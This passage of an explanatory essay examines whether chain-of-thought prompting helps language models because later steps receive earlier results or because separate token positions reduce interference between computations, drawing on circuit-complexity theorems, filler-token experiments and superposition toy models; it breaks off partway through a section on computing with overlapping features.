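# Why chain of thought helps a language model: information passed between steps, or computations kept apart on separate tokens

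## The two explanations and what each predicts

A large language model produces text one token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) at a time. It often does better on hard questions when other text comes between the question and the answer. In the best-known version, chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer and uses them as input as it continues. Google researchers showed in 2022 how much this could help. The technique spread while researchers were still struggling to explain why it worked, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute*.

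One explanation for why chain of thought helps is that later steps use the results of earlier ones. Another is that spreading the work over several tokens keeps separate computations from interfering with each other. The two are easy to confuse because a chain of thought provides both intermediate results and more tokens to compute on.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines the internals of large models using questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", which will serve as the example here. Tungsten is element 74 and carbon is element 6, so the answer is 80. The task consists of two independent lookups and an addition that needs both results.

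### Positions, layers and attention

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer handles text as a row of token positions, each with its own internal state, which is a long list of numbers (a vector). Each layer in a fixed stack reads the vector at each position and adds something to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. DeepSeek V3, one of the models Brauer and colleagues studied, has about 60 layers and about 7,000 numbers in each vector. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. One run of the input through all the layers is called a forward pass.

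Part of each layer works on every position separately. The other part, attention, lets a position read from the states of earlier positions, and it is the only route between positions within a forward pass. The position of "carbon" can therefore read from the earlier position of "tungsten", but not the reverse. Attention in each layer reads only the output of the layer below, so information travels at most L steps in one pass through a model with L layers, however long the text is (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026, *Ceiling of a Task*). A longer text makes the computation wider but does not increase its serial depth, which is the longest run of operations in which each needs the result of the one before.

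If the model answers the tungsten question at once, the last position has to produce 80 in a single forward pass, but earlier positions can do part of the work. Because "tungsten" comes after "the atomic number of", the layers at that position can already look up 74, and the layers at "carbon" can likewise look up 6. A reply to the online essay *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* argues that models work this way in general. If the prompt contains a list of capitals, the model can look up each city's country at that city's own position, which makes a question about the second item easy. If the model has to assemble the list internally, the same sort of question should be much harder, even though it takes few steps. This is an expectation, not a measurement, but it is a useful reminder that a model answering without extra tokens can still spread the computation across the positions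 in the prompt.

With chain of thought, the model ends a forward pass by choosing a token, which becomes part of the input to later passes. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) describes this as turning hidden computation into a public sequence that the model can use again. For example, once the model writes "Tungsten is 74. Carbon is 6.", both atomic numbers are in the input as text, and the model only has to add them. The paper also says that the written steps may be wrong and that later computation may ignore them.

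Researchers can also insert filler tokens, such as dots or counting numbers, that are the same for every problem. These give the model more positions to compute on but no information about the problem. They have to come after the question, because the model has no access to the question at earlier positions. Early tests found little benefit; *llms are mostly not helped by filler tokens*, a note on work at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports no gain for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2, and mixed results for GPT-4. Filler is still the obvious tool for separating the two explanations, because it adds positions without adding written intermediate results.

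### The two accounts

On the communication account, extra tokens help because later steps use results from earlier ones. In the example, the position that produces 80 can use 74 and 6, which are already worked out, instead of having to find them and add them in one pass. The theoretical support for this view is solid but limited. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* proves that enough written steps let a transformer of fixed depth solve problems that, on a widely believed conjecture, it could not solve without them.

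According to the interference account, extra tokens help because computations at separate positions interfere less with each other. Networks commonly store more features in a vector than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, and as a result the features partly overlap. If the layers at one position look up 74 and 6 at the same time, one lookup can distort the other.

Russin, Kim and colleagues, in *Step-by-step analogical reasoning in humans and neural networks*, suggest that a principle from computational neuroscience could explain some of the gain from chain of thought. According to this principle, the brain resolves conflict between representations by handling them one at a time. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers pass information to each other, found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, tracks list items in a three-dimensional part of its internal state and has trouble copying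 the right item when many items crowd that space. This result makes interference plausible, but it doesn't show that extra tokens relieve it.

### Three ways for steps to communicate

"Communication" covers several mechanisms, and an experiment that rules out one can leave the others untouched.

The most powerful channel is the written token, which re-enters the model at the first layer. Suppose the model finds the atomic number 74 only at layer 50 of 60. Ten layers remain in that pass, perhaps too few for the next step. Once the model has written "74", the next pass can use the number from the first layer and has all 60 layers to work with. A chain of T tokens thus puts the information through T passes in sequence, and He and colleagues stress that this is the only way to increase depth. The drawback is that a token carries little information. With DeepSeek V3's vocabulary of about 129,000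 tokens, it carries at most about 17 bits, while the model's internal state holds some 7,000 numbers. Seventeen bits is easily enough for an atomic number but may be too little for a half-finished calculation.

Positions can also exchange states through attention, without writing out a result. For example, one position may compute 74 by layer 20, and a later position can read it at layer 21 and build on it. A state can carry much more information than a single token, but each transfer uses up a layer, and all positions have the same number of layers. A hundred dots therefore do not allow a hundred more sequential steps. Because the dots are the same whatever the model computes, a researcher can put them all in the input beforehand and process them in one forward pass. *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning* describes filler as making the existing layers bigger and chain of thought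 as adding layers.

In the simplest arrangement, each position computes separately and only the answer position reads the results. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) describes a clear example using 3SUM, a puzzle in which the model must decide whether any three number tuples in a list add up to zero, digit by digit and modulo 10. With dots as filler tokens, each dot can attend to one pair of inputs and compute their sum. In the next layer, each dot checks whether another input cancels that sum. The final position then checks the dots for a match. Four inputs make six pairs, so six dots would be enough, and no dot needs to read another.

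The tungsten question fits this arrangement. One dot could hold 74 and another could hold 6, with neither reading the other, and the answer position would read both and add them. This is about as little communication as the task allows. Some is necessary because 80 can't be derived from either number alone, so both have to reach the same vector somewhere. An interference account of this question therefore can't deny all communication. The sensible version is that the lookups benefit from being on separate tokens, and that combining their results isn't what makes the question hard.

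The question becomes harder if we ask which element has an atomic number equal to the sum of tungsten's and carbon's. The model has to compute the sum, 80, before it can look up the element, mercury. Asking for that element's chemical symbol, Hg, adds another lookup that depends on the previous one. Doing the steps at separate positions cannot remove these dependencies.

Whether one step needs the result of another depends on the method as well as the question. The Redwood note gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Each step of Euclid's algorithm needs the result of the previous one, but a sufficiently wide network could use a cruder method that runs many independent calculations in parallel. The essay on filler tokens points out more generally that a model can compute every possible second step in advance and then discard most of them. A reply to the essay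 adds that spreading a step over more positions can save layers. A step too complicated for three layers at one position may fit in three layers if the model spreads it over many filler dots, which leaves more layers for later steps. So if filler improves performance on a task that looks serial, that doesn't prove the model used the dots for serial computation.

### More capacity is not the same as less interference

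Extra positions can help even where no two computations collide. *Think before you speak* (2023), which introduced trained "pause" tokens, argues for extra positions by counting vectors, without appealing to collisions. With K tokens in the input, a transformer computes K vectors in each layer before it produces the next token. With M dummy tokens appended, it computes K + M. In a model with 60 layers, 100 dummy tokens add 6,000 vectors, each with its own attention lookups and computation.

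The Redwood note includes a guess about how filler might help with sums. A model's addition may be noisy, and filler may let it add the same numbers at several positions and average out the error. The guess is meant mainly to illustrate how odd a broad benefit from filler would be, but it is a clear case of limited capacity without interference, since the repeated additions need not disturb one another. 3SUM is another. Twelve inputs make 66 pairs, and the small model that Pfau and colleagues trained has four layers with six attention heads each (a head is one unit that performs attention lookups). The answer position has too few lookups to fetch everything it would need, whether or not the pairs would corrupt each other.

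Interference is the narrower claim that one computation comes out worse because another uses the same internal resources at the same time. For example, suppose a model gives the atomic number of tungsten correctly 90% of the time and that of carbon 99% of the time, and hardly ever makes a mistake when it adds two numbers from the prompt. If the lookups fail independently, the model should get the sum of the two atomic numbers right about 89% of the time. A score of 60% would be a symptom, because it would mean that something goes wrong when the lookups happen together or when the model has to add numbers it has just retrieved.

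The 60% alone would not show whether the model had run out of layers or lookups, or whether the two retrievals had overlapped. The similarity of the two computations is better evidence, because overlap should do more damage when they use similar features, while a shortage of lookups should do the same damage whatever the lookups are about. I wouldn't expect to separate the two explanations completely, however, because the crowding in GPT-2's three-dimensional space is a shortage of room that appears as interference.

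### What each account predicts

The table gives the predictions of each account in its pure form. "Gain" means the improvement over answering at once.

| Test | Communication account | Interference account |
|---|---|---|
| Filler in place of written steps | The gain disappears where the task needs more serial depth than one pass has; some may survive through attention | Much of the gain survives, because the positions are still there |
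| Blocked attention between steps, with the answer position free to read all of them | Accuracy falls | Little changes |
| Shuffled steps | Accuracy falls if a step now comes before the results it needs | Little changes |
| Independent against dependent subtasks | The gain is larger for dependent subtasks | Independent subtasks gain too, and more so as their number grows |
| Similar against dissimilar subtasks | No difference | The gain is larger for similar subtasks |

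These tests are less decisive than they look. Filler removes the written result but leaves attention between positions in place. If dots worked as well as words, that would fit the interference account, extra capacity, and communication through attention equally well. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) notes that inserted tokens also change positions and attention patterns and may act as cues for how to answer, so it does not attribute the gain to extra computation alone.

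If filler tokens fail to help, that doesn't rule out the interference account either. Dots give the model more positions to compute at, but they don't determine which computation happens at which position. Neighbouring dots can receive almost the same inputs and differ mainly in position, so the model has to use position to assign tungsten to one dot and carbon to another. The written word "Tungsten" is enough to make that assignment. Pfau and colleagues found that their small models learned to use dots only with specific, dense supervision, so interference might well limit a model that still gains nothing from dots.

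Blocked attention, or attention masking, means that the researcher stops chosen positions from reading other chosen positions. Neither account predicts harm from hiding "74" from the step that looks up carbon, and both predict harm from hiding both numbers from the answer position. The test separates the accounts only where a step could use an earlier result, as the lookup of mercury could use 80. Even then, the mask blocks very little if the researcher supplies the text of the chain and writes the later step as "element 80 is mercury", because that step repeats the earlier result.

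What a shuffling experiment tests depends on when the shuffling happens. If the researcher rearranges the sentences after the model has finished its chain, the experiment tests only how the model uses them at the answer position. He et al. prove that one forward pass over the finished chain can always produce the answer, so any long serial computation is over by then. If the chain contains "the sum is 80", the model can still use that sum after the sentence has moved. Robustness to this kind of shuffle is therefore weak evidence against communication during the writing. The communication account firmly predicts worse performance when the model has to compute the steps in the wrong order, and must complete "the sum is" before it has found either number.

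Comparing independent with dependent subtasks is more promising. One question could ask for the sum of five unrelated atomic numbers, and another could require a chain of five lookups, each needing the result of the one before. Pfau and colleagues call a computation "instance-adaptive" when a later token depends on an earlier token's result, and they regard such computation as incompatible with the parallel structure of filler tokens. On the interference account, separate positions should still help with the five unrelated numbers, even though no lookup needs another's result. Extra capacity would predict the same benefit, so this comparison tests the communication account better than it tests the interference account.

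Similarity is the only row that tests for interference directly. Suppose the question replaces the atomic number of carbon with the number of strings on a standard guitar, to be added to the atomic number of tungsten. The sum is still 74 + 6, and the addition still needs both lookups, so the communication account gives no reason to expect a difference. On the interference account, two atomic numbers should be harder to handle together than an atomic number and a number of strings, and working them out at separate positions should narrow the gap. Russin and colleagues work from a related hypothesis about word puzzles, that similarity does harm when it makes the wrong pairing of words look right.

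For the comparison to be informative, the model must be equally good at the carbon and guitar lookups on their own. Addition also hides one natural mistake, swapping the two numbers, because a model that assigned 74 to carbon and 6 to tungsten would still answer 80. Subtraction would reveal the swap, because the model would answer −68 instead of 68.

Both explanations can be true, for different tasks or for different parts of one task. A long derivation may need its written results, while a question with a dozen unrelated lookups may mostly need separate places to do them. In the tungsten question, separate positions might keep the two lookups from interfering with each other, while the sum that follows depends on communication. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes a fault that involves both explanations even more closely.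 In questions with two linked lookups, the intermediate result can become so strong in the upper layers that it outweighs the final answer, as if a model asked for the symbol of element 80 answered "mercury". This is interference between two steps of one chain, but the researchers who found it improved accuracy by increasing communication between the steps, using an added connection that lets lower layers read upper-layer information from other positions.

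## Theory of problems whose steps depend on each other

The strongest support for the communication account comes from problems where each step needs the result of the one before. Theorists have proved that there are limits on how much of such a problem a transformer can solve in a single forward pass, and that writing out steps lets it exceed them. The limits hold for every possible setting of the model's weights, so better training can't overcome them.

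### Rounds of reading

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, study a puzzle called k-hop that shows where the limit comes from. In the string "baebcabebdea", the first hop starts at the last letter, a, goes back to the previous a, and takes the letter after it, which is the b in seventh place. The second hop does the same from that b, going back to the b in fourth place and taking the letter after it, so the two-hop answer is c. The second hop can't start before the first has finished, because its result depends on which of the string's four b's it starts from. Starting from the b in ninth place, for example, would lead to e.

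Attention can reach any earlier position in a single layer, however far away it is. But the second hop depends on the result of the first, so it has to happen in a later layer. A pass through L layers allows only L successive rounds of attention, and writing a result down as a token gives the model L more.

But L rounds can cover more than L steps of a problem. Suppose five books stand on a shelf in the order ABCDE, and a list gives instructions for rearranging them. "Swap" exchanges the first two books, and "move" takes the first book to the far end. The list swap, move, swap, move produces BACDE, then ACDEB, then CADEB, and then ADEBC. The order of the instructions matters, because swap followed by move turns ABCDE into ACDEB, while move followed by swap turns it into CBDEA.

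Working from left to right takes one step per instruction. But a swap followed by a move always has the same effect as moving the second book to the end, whatever the books are. Two people could therefore simplify the two halves of the list at the same time, and a third could combine their results. Combining in pairs this way takes two rounds for four instructions and about log₂ n rounds for n instructions. If every instruction were "move", one round would be enough, because the final order depends only on the remainder when the number of moves is divided by five. For eight inputs, He and colleagues count seven steps for the sequential method, three rounds for combining in pairs and one for counting.

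The theorems depend on the method of combining in pairs, which takes a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of n. That growth is slow, but a trained model has a fixed number of layers.

### What written steps add

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the input length n. For transformers, a useful resource is circuit depth. A circuit is a network of logic gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. The first three classes below allow the number of gates to grow polynomially, or no faster than some fixed power of n.

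| Class | Problems in it |
|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Those that circuits of fixed depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. Such circuits can add two numbers but can't tell whether a string has an odd number of ones (its parity). |
| TC⁰ | The same with added majority gates, which make it possible to count, multiply and sort. |
| NC¹ | Those that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to log n. Composing permutations, as in the book puzzle, belongs here. |
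| L | Those that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n. |
| NL | Those that a computer with the same memory can solve if it may also make lucky guesses, such as whether one-way roads connect two towns. |
| P | Those that a computer can solve in polynomial time. |
| P/poly | Those that circuits with polynomially many gates can solve, with a different circuit for each n if necessary. |

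Each class contains the ones above it. From TC⁰ up to P, however, nobody has proved that any two neighbours differ.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only TC⁰ problems in one pass if it stores each number in about log n bits, where n is the input length. That is enough precision for attention to count by averaging over all n positions. Real models use a fixed number of bits and round after every operation. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* proves that one pass of such a model stays within AC⁰, so on long enough inputs it can't even compute parity. The paper also confirms the TC⁰ limit for log n bits with rounding at each step when the numbers are fixed-point, but leaves the floating-point case open.

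Barrington's theorem makes the book puzzle a good test. It shows that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, because a very shallow circuit can rewrite any NC¹ problem as a list of such permutations. If a transformer of fixed depth could solve the puzzle in one pass for lists of every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe they differ.

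*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* proves that a transformer can carry out any circuit with T gates if it writes T steps, even with fixed precision and internal vectors of only about log n numbers, where n is the input length. The construction uses one token for each gate. The position encoding, which marks each token's place in the text, also stores the type of the next gate and the location of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two values, the rest of the layer computes the gate, and the model writes the result. Later steps can read that value as input at the first layer, however deep the gate is in the circuit. With polynomially many steps, these transformers solve exactly the problems in P/poly. The circuit depends on n, so the theorem allows a different transformer for each input length.

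*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how one transformer can imitate a finite-state machine on inputs of any length. A finite-state machine reads one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. The bookshelf is such a machine, with one state for each of its 120 possible orders. At each step, the model reads the state it last wrote, uses attention to fetch the next instruction, and writes the new state. A list of n instructions therefore takes about n tokens. The same idea extends to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with one written step for each step of the machine.

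These constructions assume numbers of about log n bits and idealised attention, in which each head gives equal weight to some positions and none to the rest. They also use a slightly generalised form of normalisation (the rescaling of vectors between operations), and the Turing machine result requires that a position not attend to itself. Merrill and Sabharwal's upper limits on what the model can compute hold without these architectural assumptions. Only the written text carries over from one pass to the next, so a simulation needs memory for that text and about log n more. A chain of about log n steps therefore keeps the model within L. About n steps are enough to simulate any finite-state machine, about n² steps are enough for the road problem, and polynomially many steps let the model solve exactly the problems in P.

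A short chain adds little because a wide enough circuit can try every possible chain at once and keep the one that is consistent. Ten tokens that can each be only 0 or 1, for example, have 1,024 possible contents. With about log n tokens, the number of possible chains is still polynomial in n, so a polynomial-size circuit can try them all. Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a concrete reasoning problem on which a chain that short would help.

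Much less is known about the shortest chain a given problem needs. According to *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), parity, multiplication and finding a median all take a number of steps proportional to n, at least for transformers whose attention heads each read a single position. A transformer that averages over many positions can compute parity in one pass by counting, so such results depend heavily on the type of attention.

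A chain of thought also gives a model more to learn from during training, which could explain a gain even if serial computation played no part. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* separates the two effects by training small transformers to compose permutations of five objects. One group learned to write each partial result and read it back. Another was trained to predict the same partial results but could not use them as input. Only the models that read their results back did well. Without a chain, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate for guessing a number from one to five.

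### Hops that double with each layer

Sanford and colleagues prove that a transformer with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers can solve the k-hop puzzle in one pass, even though the hops appear to require one step each. Two layers are enough to compute, at every position, where the first hop leads. In the next layer, each position retrieves the pointer stored at its target, which shows where two hops lead. Each further layer doubles the number of hops, so sixteen hops take six layers.

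Models learned much the same solution in training as the mathematical construction uses. Sanford and colleagues trained models of 500,000 to 5 million parameters on strings of 100 letters. Models with four layers could handle up to four hops, those with five layers up to eight, and those with six layers up to sixteen, the most tested. The models' attention patterns also corresponded closely to the construction's intermediate hops.

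Written steps can make up for missing layers here, but more slowly. Each added layer can double the number of hops a model can follow, while each token adds about one hop in a one-layer model. Such a model needs at least k tokens for k hops, unless it is very wide relative to the length of the string. Counting the hops in a question can therefore badly overestimate the serial depth it requires.

Sanford and colleagues show that models of limited width still need a number of layers proportional to log k, if a conjecture about networked computers holds. The conjecture is that computers with limited memory need about log N rounds of messages to tell one ring of N points from two rings of N/2.

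### What a trained model can do without its chain

A proof that suitable weights exist does not show what a trained model does with its chain. He et al. ask how accurate a transformer trained by any method can be once its chain has lost its content. They treat a forward pass as a shallow circuit (one of fixed depth and polynomial size) and define the *ceiling* of a task as the best accuracy such a circuit can reach. Any accuracy above the ceiling must come from serial work. If the ceiling equals the guessing rate, that includes all accuracy above chance.

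The book puzzle falls just short of that extreme. Guessing one of the 120 orders succeeds 1 time in 120, but a shallow circuit can raise the rate to 1 in 60 by counting the swaps, because whether the count is odd or even rules out half of the orders. To remove this shortcut, He and colleagues use the group A₅, the 60 permutations that an even number of swaps can produce. For long lists, a shallow circuit then cannot beat the guessing rate of 1 in 60.

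This holds for random lists as well as for chosen hard ones, because any list can be disguised as a random one. Between each pair of neighbouring permutations, we can insert a random permutation and its inverse, and merge each with the neighbour beside it. The insertions cancel in the final product, and a random change at either end is easy to undo. If a shallow circuit did even slightly better than guessing on random lists, running it on many disguised copies would give the answer for any list, which would put an NC¹ problem in TC⁰.

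The necessity theorem covers any replacement for the chain that doesn't depend on the chain's content, such as filler tokens, random tokens or repetitions of the question. The model may have run thousands of passes to write its chain, but none of that work reaches the answer after the replacement. The model then answers from one pass over the question and some uninformative text, so its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling.

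The depth theorem implies that no shallow procedure can write a good enough chain for a serial task. If the imitation chains closely resembled the real ones, the model would answer almost as well from them, but the whole procedure would be shallow and so subject to the accuracy ceiling for shallow procedures. The difference between imitation and real chains must therefore be at least as large as the gap between the model's accuracy and that ceiling. On the scale used by He and colleagues, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common, the difference has to be about 0.98 for a model that always solves long A₅ lists. The tokens of a successful chain must build on one another over a number of rounds that grows with the input.

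By the locality theorem, a model can read the answer from the finished chain in one pass. If accuracy holds after the chain is cut or shuffled, the answer was still readable in what remained. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret. He et al. construct two models that write identical chains, but after a shuffle one keeps perfect accuracy while the other falls almost to chance.

#### Small models on lists of permutations

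The small transformers that He and colleagues trained from scratch closely matched the predictions for A₅. With a chain of running products, they solved lists of every length up to 128 with 100% accuracy. When filler, random tokens or a template replaced the chain, accuracy was between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models trained further by reinforcement learning on final answers alone reached 71% to 80% with their chains and also fell to chance without them.

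Other models had to answer without a chain, although they were trained with the correct running product at every position. They tracked the product for about 8 permutations with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. The lists had at most 128 permutations, so the eight-layer figure may partly reflect that limit. Still, a limit on serial depth would produce this trend.

Another result has less to do with the theorem. Models trained to write only every second running product stayed at chance, although each step added only two permutations. Four-layer models had tracked about 30 permutations without a chain, so a step of two was clearly possible, but the models did not learn it.

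#### Open-weight reasoning models

He and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on a version of the A₅ task written in words. An object starts in one of 60 named orientations and undergoes a list of rotations, and the prompt describes what each rotation does. With its full chain, the largest model named the correct final orientation in 62% of cases for four rotations and 29% for eight. With filler of the same length, or with no chain, no model scored above 3% at any list length.

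The controls are evidence against the depth limit as the explanation. The researchers gave the models the same problem with two groups whose ceiling is 100%, including one in which counting is enough. They expected filler to do almost no harm there, but for lists of four, the largest model's accuracy fell from 60% to 1% on one group and from 65% to 3% on the other. Filler also reduced the model's accuracy at counting marked items in a text, by 2 percentage points with the shortest texts and 80 with the longest. These models evidently work through such problems step by step even when a parallel method exists, and they can't switch to another method when the steps are removed.

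Nobody knows the upper limit on what models can solve in competition mathematics without a chain of thought, but replacing the chain with filler lowered the accuracy of four models on the MATH-500 benchmark by 52 to 60 percentage points. The models were Qwen3-32B and three smaller ones distilled from DeepSeek-R1. With filler, they still solved 13% to 33% of the problems, and Qwen3-32B solved the most. Its accuracy also fell by 82 points on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics contest, and by 69 points on the 2025 problems.

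Accuracy fell in proportion to how much of the chain was cut from the end. On the 2024 contest, Qwen3-32B scored 13%, 33% and 60% when given the first quarter, half and three quarters of its chain. The retained text already contained the correct answer for 16%, 38% and 68% of the problems, so the model was mostly copying answers from its chain. Shuffling whole sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Shuffling individual tokens was as harmful as removing the chain, although the answer was still intact in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains. He and colleagues attribute this drop to the serial work of restoring the order, but their pair of models with identical chains shows why such a drop can't confirm that explanation.

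These results are strong evidence that reasoning models use the content of their chains, but weaker evidence about why that content helps, because the chain mattered just as much on problems that don't require serial depth.

### How far the proofs reach

The limits all concern inputs that grow without bound. There are only about 13 million possible lists of four elements from A₅, so a large enough circuit could store every answer. The theorems are still less applicable to the tungsten question. Even the version that asks for the chemical symbol of element 80 has a small, fixed number of dependent steps, so no theorem about growing inputs rules out a model answering it in one pass.

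Lists of realistic length also need few rounds compared with the number of layers in a large model. Combining a million permutations in pairs takes 20 rounds, and DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers. Each round might need more than one layer, but depth alone doesn't explain why a large model fails on four rotations.

Some recent work measures the serial depth of actual networks instead. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) gives an algorithm for computing an upper bound on the serial computation a network can do without passing through readable text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports an upper bound of 21,235 for Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B with 256,000 tokens of text. This figure counts operations much smaller than whole layers, and it doesn't measure how much of that depth the model uses. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*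 (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that a related measure mostly follows the number of layers and has grown only slowly in recent years. If newer models do much better without a chain of thought, additional depth is probably not the main reason.

The results on permutations at log n precision depend on the unproven conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, though few theorists expect them to be equal. At fixed precision, a model can compute the parity of a long input by writing out a chain of thought, and it has been proved unconditionally that it can't do so in one pass.

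*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) goes further and proves, without relying on any conjecture, that a model with L layers can't compose L functions in sequence if it is too small for its prompt. The theorem applies only when the number of attention heads, multiplied by the dimension of each head and the bits of precision, is at most n^(2^(−4L)), where n is the prompt's length in tokens. For two layers and a prompt of a million tokens, that limit is about 1.06, whereas a modest model with eight heads of 64 dimensions and 16-bit numbers has a product of 8,192. The theorem therefore establishes a limitation in principle but doesn't restrict any model in use.

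A proof that a model could solve a problem also doesn't mean that training will find the solution, as Merrill and Sabharwal note about their own constructions. In experiments by He and colleagues, training on one of the control groups did not find the shallow solution that exists for every list. Without a chain of thought, their small models learned only the part of the product that counting can reveal and guessed among the four remaining possibilities, so their accuracy stayed at 25%.

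With those limits in mind, the theorems still distinguish between the two accounts on serial problems. The single pass in the proofs may have polynomially many positions and polynomially wide vectors. That is enough room to keep every computation separate, yet the pass still fails on long A₅ lists if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Less interference therefore can't fully explain why a chain succeeds there, because later passes have to receive results from earlier ones. Those results don't have to be words, since He and colleagues extend their theorems to models that feed an internal vector back as input. The running product in A₅ would take less than six bits in either form.

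The same mathematics is of almost no use for parallel problems. Adding up a long list of numbers is in TC⁰, so its ceiling is 100% and the necessity theorem allows a model to succeed without a chain. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a chain should make no difference on such problems, or should do harm by adding noise. The theorems don't imply this, and the Qwen3 models relied on their chains for parallel problems too. Even with a ceiling of 100%, a chain might help with a sum of unrelated atomic numbers because it separates the lookups, because one position has too little room for them, or because training taught the model only the step-by-step method.

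## Theory of limited room at one position

The serial-depth theorems assume ample room at every position. A real model has a few thousand numbers at each position, and the lookups for tungsten and carbon have to share them with everything else the model is tracking there.

### Features that share dimensions

A common working assumption is that a network represents each feature of its input, such as "this word names a metal", as a direction in its vectors. A layer activates the feature by adding a multiple of that direction, and later layers read it by measuring how far the vector points in that direction. Each reading is exact if all the directions are at right angles to one another. A space with d dimensions can hold only d directions like this, but the number it can hold that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with d.

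In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network kept only the two most important ones. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

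The pentagon shows how overlapping features can cause errors. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so if one feature is active with strength 1, its two neighbours have readings of 0.31 and the other two have readings of −0.81. The network can remove these false readings by subtracting about 0.31 from every reading and then setting negative results to zero. This fails when two features that aren't neighbours are active together at strength 1. Each of them then has a reading of only 0.19, while the inactive feature between them has a reading of 0.62. After the subtraction, only the inactive feature's reading is above zero, so the output wrongly shows that feature as active and the two active features as inactive.

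Training accepts this risk because it rarely matters. In a simplified version without the final step that removes negative numbers, the loss (the error that training minimises) is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and Iᵢ is its importance. The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. In this linear version, overlap never pays. Removing negative numbers makes negative overlap harmless as long as only one feature is active. With five features that are each absent 90% of the time, two or more are active in only 8% of inputs, so most of the cost disappears.

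Superposition therefore relies on features seldom being needed together, and a question with two similar lookups is a natural case where they are. In the extreme case, two features are stored as opposite directions and cancel completely when equally active. Atomic numbers may not interfere with each other like this in a language model. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over from their toy networks to real ones.

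### How much noise to expect

As an illustration, not a measurement of any model, suppose each feature is a random vector of length 1 in d dimensions. The overlap between two features averages zero, with a variance of 1/d. If k features are active with strength 1, their overlaps with some other feature add up to noise with a standard deviation of about √(k/d). For d = 4,096 and k = 64, that is 0.125. If the model spreads the 64 features evenly over eight positions, each position has eight of them and the noise there falls to 0.044.

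How much it helps to spread features across positions depends on how the model uses the reading. Suppose it treats any reading above 0.5 as "active". With noise of 0.125, that threshold is four standard deviations away, and an inactive feature crosses it about once in 32,000 readings. A layer that checked 100,000 stored features would make about three false detections. With noise of 0.044, the threshold is more than eleven standard deviations away, and false detections practically never happen. But with only 16 active features at a position, the threshold is already eight standard deviations away, so spreading them out would gain practically nothing. On this estimate, extra positions should hardly help until a position is crowded, and then the benefit should appear abruptly.

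The estimate also makes random overlap an unlikely explanation for trouble with two atomic numbers. DeepSeek V3 has about 7,000 dimensions, so it would take around 110 active features to produce noise of 0.125, and one more lookup should add only a few features. For interference to explain the tungsten question, the two lookups would have to overlap far more than they would by chance, perhaps because both use the same small part of the vector. The three-dimensional space in which GPT-2 tracks list items would be small enough for this, since a single other item in a random direction produces noise of 0.58 there.

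Learned features, however, aren't arranged randomly. The pairs and pentagons are regular, and Elhage and colleagues found that each feature often overlaps with only a few others. So training can separate features that often occur together, but can fail to separate ones that were rarely combined in the training data. Features also differ in how well the network stores them. In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), more frequent features tended to have longer vectors, and most features had a length near either 1 or 0. A rare fact may therefore be hard to read even at a position where the network is computing nothing else.

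The calculation also assumes that all 64 features can be divided among the eight positions. If 32 of them describe context that every position needs, each position has 36 active features and the noise falls only to 0.094.

Finally, the model has to combine the results. If the answer position copied all 64 features from the other eight positions, its noise would return to 0.125. Spreading the work out helps only if each position finishes its part and passes on something smaller. If each passes on one result, the answer position receives eight features and the noise stays at 0.044. For the tungsten question, this would mean sending 74 and 6 to the answer position, without whatever the model needed to find them.

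### Computing with overlapping features

Storing features is easier than computing with them. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) call a set of features "linearly represented with interference ε" if, for each feature, a fixed weighted sum of the vector's entries is within ε of the feature's value, 0 or 1, on every input. A weaker definition, requiring only that some threshold separate the inputs where a feature is active from those where it is inactive, isn't enough for further computation, because the gap between the two groups can be so small that the next layer can't reliably combine two features.

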